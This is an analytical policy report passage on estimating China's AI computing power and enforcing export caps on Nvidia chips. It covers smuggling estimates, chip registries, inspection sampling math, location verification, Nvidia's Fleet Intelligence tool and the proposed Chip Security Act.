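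A stricter method counts only shipments whose records name a restricted chip. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 such shipments from 2023 to 2025. They went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China and were worth $13.4 million. The Malaysian gap is about 240 times as large. C4ADS also found at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought over about six months. It says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The shipment count misses servers that smugglers label as electrical components.

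The records that do name chips aren't always reliable either. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, some of the most valuable shipments had suspiciously round import values and no recorded weight or freight cost. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth in one day in March 2025. If that is part of the $13.4 million, a mistake in that day's records could change the total by almost two-thirds.

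### Chips from Chinese companies

An American cap on China's total computing power would also have to include the chips that Chinese companies make. ChinaTalk estimates these at 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of these, and at least nine other companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, account for the rest.

ChinaTalk's figures add up to about 2.4 million Chinese chips, which have on average a little over a third of an H100's computing power. A cap on the number of chips would count this as a larger supply than 2 million H100s.

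The conversion to H100-equivalents relies on the speeds that manufacturers claim. ChinaTalk counts each Ascend 910C as about 0.77 H100s. If 0.6 is more realistic, as reports of its performance at inference suggest, Huawei's 650,000 Ascend 910Cs are equivalent to 390,000 H100s rather than 499,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, but cautions that this too is based on rated speed.

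Arithmetic speed may also be becoming a worse measure of what chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times in a year. Its capacity for "agentic inference" (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times over the same period, by an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. Analysts who agree on how many chips of each type China has could therefore still disagree about how much China can do with them.

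Estimates for a single year are much lower than ChinaTalk's total, which covers all the chips made so far. IFP calculates that about a million imported chips, mostly H200s, would give China four times as much computing power as it could manufacture in 2026. That puts its production at roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. McGuire estimates that a million H200s would increase China's new computing power in 2026 by 250 percent, which implies about 400,000 H100-equivalents without them, though his figure may include more than domestic chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

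Researchers can also list the data centres they know about and add up what is in them. The Federal Reserve (2026) used such data to compare countries' computing power. The data for China cover only verified systems, and Federal Reserve staff treat them as a lower bound. The staff left China out of a chart of planned expansion because they had too little information.

### How precisely officials could enforce a cap

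ChinaTalk put all of its estimates together in H100-equivalents.

| Source of computing power | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese companies' chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk author instead estimated how much computing power China's AI models would need, and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two authors compared their results only after finishing. But ChinaTalk says it is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

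Officials can enforce a cap only as precisely as they can estimate what the buyer already has. Suppose the United States wanted to limit China to 3 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips. On ChinaTalk's range, China might be 1.2 million below the limit or 1.8 million above it. Depending on which estimate it believed, BIS could reasonably approve another million H200s or stop all sales. An exporter's lawyers could easily find an expert to defend the lower estimate.

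A cap on imports by a third country would need less guesswork, because BIS could add up the licences it had approved. But that total would include chips that had since left the country. If smugglers had moved 70,000 chips from Malaysia to China, BIS would still count them against Malaysia's cap, which would leave less for honest Malaysian buyers, and the chips would not appear in any total for China.

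Rough estimates are useful when someone is far over a limit. If a company is allowed 5,000 chips and the evidence suggests it has between 20,000 and 80,000, officials can open an investigation without a better estimate. Rough estimates are much less useful for section 744.24, whose threshold is equivalent to about 757 H100s. No national estimate is accurate to within a few hundred chips, and in any case BIS needs to know what one customer rents from one operator.

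The US government may have better figures than the public. ChinaTalk hopes it does, and suggests requiring cloud companies to identify their customers so that officials wouldn't have to guess. In 2025, CNAS urged intelligence agencies to give export-control enforcement top priority, which suggests it didn't think they were collecting enough information.

### What sellers know

Sellers have much better information than outside researchers. Nvidia knows how many H200s it has shipped, while researchers may have to estimate the number by dividing its revenue by an estimated price. Server builders also record the serial numbers of what they sell. These records are enough to check a limit on shipments to China, like the one in the January 2026 rule, fairly well.

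Serial numbers can also connect a diverted server to its first buyer. After investigators found a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, its Taiwanese builder, Gigabyte, traced it to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had the required export permits and a signed agreement not to divert the equipment, but its records ended with the delivery, so it had to ask the customer how the rack had got to Shanghai. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* describes a similar case, in which journalists matched the serial numbers of servers in Shanghai to a sale by Dell in Singapore but could not establish what had happened between the sale and the servers' arrival in Shanghai.

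If Nvidia sells chips to a server builder, only the builder's records show which data centre received them. Somebody has to combine the two companies' records to trace the chips, and the governments that need this information often have neither set. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer records.

A seller may also fail to make good use of its records. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*, citing The New York Times, reports that Nvidia hardware worth more than $800 million still reached a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia between October 2025 and February 2026. Journalists found the shipping records, but Nvidia has only about three dozen people working on trade compliance, and it has not explained why the shipments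 continued.

Even perfect sales records would go out of date when a buyer resold a chip. To enforce a cap on what buyers hold, someone would have to record each resale, as a chip registry would, and check that the chip was at its recorded location.

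## What inspections and location checks can establish

A chip registry would let officials compare the chips a buyer should have with the chips it has. They would want to know whether each registered chip is still at its recorded location. To enforce a cap, they would also need to know whether the buyer has any unregistered chips.

Suppose a company may hold 10,000 H100s, the registry lists 10,000 in its data centre, and inspectors find every one. If the company keeps another 5,000 smuggled H100s in a building the inspectors don't know about, it passes the inspection despite being 50 percent over its cap. Under a per-chip threshold, officials mostly need to know whether licensed chips have gone to China, so finding the registered chips gives them much of the evidence they need. To enforce a cap on total computing power or number of chips, they also need evidence that the company has no others.

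### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to look at every registered chip. If a fraction p of the chips is missing and the inspectors pick n serial numbers at random, the chance that at least one of those chips is missing is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of the chips is missing and inspectors pick n chips at random, the chance that all n are there is about (1 − p)^n. If 5 percent of the chips are missing, checking 59 gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1 percent are missing, they need to check 299 for the same chance.

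The size of the fleet hardly matters, because the formula depends on the share of chips missing, not their number. The formula is slightly too cautious for small fleets, where each check leaves noticeably fewer chips to choose from, but the table allows for this.

| Registered chips | Checks needed if 5% are missing | Checks needed if 1% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57 | 258 |
| 100,000 | 59 | 298 |
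| 1,000,000 | 59 | 299 |

In a large fleet, however, a small share can be a lot of chips. One percent of a million is 10,000 chips, about 13 times the 757 H100s that a data centre can provide to a restricted company without a licence. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting that 757 of a million chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,950.

Inspectors have to pick serial numbers from the registry, because picking from the chips on site can't reveal which ones are missing. If the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's inventory weren't at its sites, seven serial numbers picked at random from its imports would have had a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The picks also have to be spread across racks, because chips usually leave a data centre a server or a rack at a time. An inspector who checks 59 chips in one rack learns little about the other racks.

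Each company also needs its own sample. Suppose a country has 200,000 registered chips, and a front company has sent all 1,000 of its chips to China. Those are 0.5 percent of the country's chips, so a national sample of 59 has about a 26 percent chance of including one. Checking any single chip registered to the front company would show that it was missing. But if BIS sampled 59 chips from each of 300 companies, it would have to check 17,700.

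A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which the operator replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year. At that rate, if nobody updated the registry for a year, a sample of 299 chips would have about a 74 percent chance of including at least one that had failed. Officials who treated every missing chip as smuggled would accuse many honest operators.

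### What a registry would have to include

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners. BIS already has some of this information, since licence applications and export filings give quantities and buyers. But those records cover past shipments and don't show what a data centre holds today, and the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Data centres with validated status had to keep such logs and report twice a year, but BIS abolished that status in November 2026.

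Ideally, the registry would also cover resales abroad, which would require cooperation from resellers and foreign governments. Even then, a registry of exports would leave out chips sold inside the United States. The smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper bought their chips there and never declared the export.

Chipmakers could instead register every chip at the factory, including those for American customers. If someone later smuggled a chip out of Texas, it would already be on the list, and inspectors could discover that it was missing. Many chips that would otherwise be undeclared would then be on record, which would make them much easier to look for. However, American companies would have to report chips they never intended to export, and the registry would not cover chips that Huawei makes. It would include chips sold before it began only if the sellers supplied the old serial numbers.

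### Ten ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten methods that they think BIS or companies could introduce within about a year. They rate a method's effectiveness as high if even a well-resourced, state-linked organisation would find it difficult to evade, medium if a sophisticated organisation could evade it, and low if a moderately resourced one could. The ratings are based on their judgement, not on tests. "Relatively established" methods resemble something already in use but would need some changes. The last column is not part of their assessment.

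| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Rules it could help to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | All three, for direct sales |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | All three, at known sites |
| Video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | All three, at known sites |
| Video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | All three, at known sites |
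| Short-notice return requests | Novel | High | Per-chip threshold; caps for registered chips only |
| Location verification | Novel | High | Per-chip threshold; caps for registered chips only |
| Stricter know-your-customer checks | Established | Medium | All three |
| Audits of know-your-customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | All three |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Relatively established | Low | Per-chip threshold, if the licence depends on use |
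| Audits of rented computing power | Novel | Medium | Caps that cover remote access |

Checking a cap on total computing power takes one more step than checking a cap on the number of chips, because inspectors also have to identify each chip's model to look up its TPP. This is easy if they have a genuine serial number.

### Documents

An auditor can pick chips at random and follow each one through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records from the manufacturer to the final data centre. If the licence covers 500 chips and the warehouse received 400, someone has to explain the difference. Software could read much of this paperwork.

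Document tracing is vulnerable to forgery. The trail also becomes hard to follow once a foreign company resells the chips, because an auditor would need that company's records. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend document tracing mainly to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. This check is useful, but most of the known smuggling cases involve resale or a false buyer.

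### Site visits and video

Before a site visit, the company sends inspectors its export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet them. The inspectors then check a random sample of serial numbers against the inventory and BIS's records. Even without exact records, they can tell that something is wrong if a company has supposedly bought tens of thousands of chips but its building has room for only a few hundred.

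Large machines such as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell platform, which Huang described as weighing nearly two tons, should be easy to count, but inspectors also need to confirm that they are real. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers because the real ones had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend verifying the identity of the people present, checking labels for signs of tampering and making sure that the equipment works.

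The strongest check is attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key. Attestation takes longer than reading a sticker, but inspectors could count all the racks and test only a random sample of chips this way.

Dummy servers help a buyer that has fewer chips than it should because it has passed some to others. A buyer that has exceeded a cap wants to appear to have fewer chips than it does, so it only has to keep some of them elsewhere. Better tests for dummy servers would therefore help enforce a per-chip threshold more than a cap.

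Inspectors may also fail to get in. According to The Korea Times, Huang told senators Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list after Nvidia could not inspect some shipments. A seller can reasonably stop supplying a customer that won't show what it did with its last delivery, even though a refusal doesn't prove that chips are missing. The threat of losing supply is weaker against a customer that already has all the chips it needs.

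Video is cheaper than a visit. A data centre can install fixed cameras, or its staff can carry a camera around while an auditor tells them where to go. The main danger is that the video is fake or prerecorded, and AI has made faking easier. To make it harder, the auditor can ask staff to do something unpredictable, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras can use a cryptographic certificate to show that the video comes from that device, and each can be placed in view of another camera that would record any tampering.

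The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident containers. But a camera in a data centre records only what happens there, so it can't rule out a second data centre elsewhere.

### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also choose a few serial numbers at random and tell the owner to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. BIS would check and return the chips, and investigate further if any arrived late, showed signs of tampering or didn't arrive.

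This saves inspectors the journey, and data centres already have routines for replacing failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS lend the owner a replacement from a reserve. At $25,000 to $32,000 per H100, a reserve of 59 would cost $1.5 million to $1.9 million. But their evidence that owners can easily remove a chip comes from A100s and H100s, and removing one from a rack whose chips work as a single machine may be more disruptive.

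Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a genuine chip with another chip's serial number. To limit the cost, BIS could start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A returned chip shows that the owner could get hold of it quickly, but not that it had been in its registered rack. Owners also won't be asked for chips that aren't on the registry.

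### Location verification

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and starts a timer.
2. The chip answers, using its cryptographic key to prove which chip it is.
3. The server checks the answer and stops the timer.
4. The delay gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

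Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signal takes four milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, it has travelled at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres from the server. China is over 1,500 kilometres from the Malaysian state of Johor, so the round trip between a server in Johor and a chip in China would take at least 15 milliseconds.

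The calculation gives only a maximum distance, because messages take detours and wait in queues. CSET says the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from another nearby. Location verification is therefore better suited to a rule about which countries a chip may go to than to section 744.24, which applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. It also can't show who is renting the chip.

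A chip can respond to a location check only when it is switched on and connected, so officials learn nothing from these checks while it is on a ship or in a warehouse. A chip that never responds may be in storage, broken or in China. The number of chips that respond from a country is therefore the minimum number there. Officials can use this count to show that a buyer has exceeded a cap, but not that the buyer has stayed within it.

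Engineers have built a rudimentary location-verification system for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS's summary of the study they cite for these figures, gives a lower estimate of under $1 million to set up and maintain the system for several years. Even at $12.5 million a year, the servers would cost less than $2 a year for each of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025.

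Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of location verification as high, which seems generous. They warn that someone could distort the delays or take control of one of the servers that check location, and they recommend placing more of these servers near high-risk countries to make this harder. A state-backed company might manage such an attack, but a broker who has just moved 74 servers would probably find it easier to leave them disconnected from the ones that check their location.

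### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install an open-source program on their servers that collects data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. The tool works with Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, but it offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so officials can be less sure of the older chips' identity.

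On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1.4 percent of the 7 million that Nvidia had sold outside China a year earlier, and fewer than Megaspeed alone is said to have imported.

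Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to customers that refuse. The requirement seems to leave out American companies with data centres abroad and companies that buy chips for their own use. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. It will need to, because a customer that diverts chips is unlikely to install the software on them afterwards.

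Some of Nvidia's partners worry about delays. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed checks now faced another layer of compliance. He was willing to promise to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get their chips approved. If BIS counted such a promise in favour of approving a licence, operators would have a commercial reason to accept monitoring.

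### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act had not yet become law, but she reports that it had changed very little.

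The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies send abroad. The committee's version lets the department choose among several options, including regular inspections, statements from companies and location verification. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that one option is enough to comply. The department could therefore carry out the bill without requiring location verification for any chip.

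Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would give a dishonest operator time to move things. The criticism is reasonable, though the department could presumably make the inspections unannounced. Rehman's other complaint is that the department would have up to a year to introduce the requirement. As the committee worded it, the requirement would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it might not cover chips already in foreign data centres until their owners transferred them.

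The Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Judging by the gap at Megaspeed, this requirement could make a difference even without new technology.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The company's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, but "untested" is still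 a fair description, because an optional monitoring tool doesn't have to withstand a determined attempt to fool it.

Nvidia also objected in August 2025 that hackers could exploit a secret backdoor or a "kill switch", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This objection applies less to location verification, since a chip can answer a timed message without having a remote off switch. It applies more to a bill that Foster plans for 2027, which would require an advanced chip to pass a licence check before it could connect and operate. A fault in that system or an attack on it might shut down honest customers' chips.

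### Customers and rented computing power

Stricter know-your-customer checks would look for hidden owners before a sale. The seller would collect the names of the buyer's parent companies, directors and main shareholders, compare them with government blacklists and search company records for links to Chinese firms. This matters for caps because it can reveal that ten small buyers have the same owner. The search can miss owners if the records are incomplete or wrong, and it can't show what the buyer does after the sale.

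Auditors could then check whether the sellers had done this properly. A dishonest seller might not report a customer that had bought enough chips to require closer scrutiny, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS automatically compare these reports with licences and shipping records. If a customer had received 5,000 chips and nobody had filed a report on it, the comparison would show that a report was missing.

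A simpler check is to compare a buyer's stated purpose with its normal business. A property company that orders AI servers warrants further questions. But anyone planning to divert many chips can set up or buy a company that would plausibly need AI servers.

For rented chips, auditors could review a cloud company's allocation logs and bills. Avellar and Grunewald propose calculating each customer's total use as follows:

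FLOP = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

For example, 700 H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak speed would perform about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, as would 1,400 H100s running at the same speed for 15 days. But only the larger group is above the threshold in section 744.24, at 22.2 million TPP compared with 11.1 million for the smaller one. Avellar and Grunewald wrote before BIS introduced that threshold. To enforce it, an auditor would have to find the largest number of chips the customer had at any one time, which the same logs should show.

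Cloud companies would submit these reports twice a year, so a customer could complete a fairly large training run before anyone looked at the figures. A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies. The proposed remedy is for the companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. BIS will probably need something like this to stop a restricted company from renting 757 H100s from each of many operators.

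### Who would do the work

According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS was struggling in July 2026 to carry out its existing checks because of its small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration had asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not be enough. That money would have to cover all the goods BIS controls, not just chips. BIS is also short of licensing staff.

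If each site visit took two inspectors one week, including travel and the report, BIS would need about 13 full-time inspectors to visit 300 foreign operators a year. They would also need permission from the host government, which has 60 days to give it, and a company that heard about the request early could move many servers in that time.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, which it does not do now. Accredited firms could review documents, visit data centres, supervise video inspections and examine know-your-customer checks. They would report their findings in a standard format, and BIS staff would concentrate on suspicious cases. An exporter could make access for an auditor a condition of sale, which might be quicker than waiting for a government's permission.

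An auditor might be reluctant to upset the company that pays it, so BIS could assign auditors itself, withdraw accreditation from careless ones and repeat a random sample of their inspections. If 5 percent of an auditor's reports were wrong, repeating 59 inspections would give BIS a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong report, assuming that its own inspectors didn't make the same mistake.

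Location verification would need less government labour, because chipmakers could run the servers and officials would investigate only chips that responded from the wrong place or not at all. Avellar and Grunewald recommend delay measurements for every chip, video when something seems odd and visits for the most serious cases. The amount of labour saved depends on how often chips in permitted locations fail to respond. If 2 percent of a million chips failed to respond on a given day, someone would have to investigate 20,000 chips.

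### Chips that nobody has declared

The IAEA learned in Iraq that careful inspections of known sites can miss activity elsewhere. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, its inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and did not detect the country's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency then began using everything it could find out about a country's nuclear capabilities to decide what to inspect. Avellar and Grunewald draw the same lesson for chips, and suggest that their methods could later help monitor international agreements on AI.

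For chips, this wider search would cover electricity use, customs records, factory output and intelligence about construction. A hidden site with 10,000 B200s would need about 27 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from the electricity company. But officials would still have to distinguish the site from other data centres, and a government that wanted to hide it could tell the electricity company not to help. A buyer could also divide the chips among smaller sites.

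The sampling formula also works for hidden sites in principle, but the odds of finding one are unknown. Inspectors can control the odds for registered chips by choosing how many to check, but nobody knows whether the chance of finding a particular hidden site in a given year is 20 percent or 2 percent. If each year's chance is independent of the others, investigators would have a 67 percent chance of finding the site within five years at the higher rate and about a 10 percent chance at the lower rate.

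Informants may know things that inspectors cannot see. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information. An employee whose information led to a $100 million fine would receive at least $10 million, which is a strong reason to report hidden servers. The bill would also protect informants from retaliation by their employers and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. It went next to the House. The bill would probably work better in Singapore or Malaysia than in China, where an informant would take a much greater personal risk and the smuggler might never pay the fine.

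A factory registry would help inspectors work out the maximum number of chips that could be hidden. If manufacturers had registered 1 million chips of one model and inspectors had reliably accounted for 970,000, at most 30,000 of that model could be unaccounted for. Sales estimates aren't accurate enough for this calculation. But the calculation would leave out Chinese-made chips unless China declared them and admitted inspectors to its own factories and data centres. An American export rule can't require that, though an international agreement might.

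How much a hidden stock of chips matters depends on what it is used for. If a country had agreed to a cap of 1 million H100-equivalents, another 50,000 held in secret would exceed the cap by 5 percent and do little to change who could train the largest models. But 50,000 is also 66 times what a restricted company can rent from one data centre without a licence. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing power.
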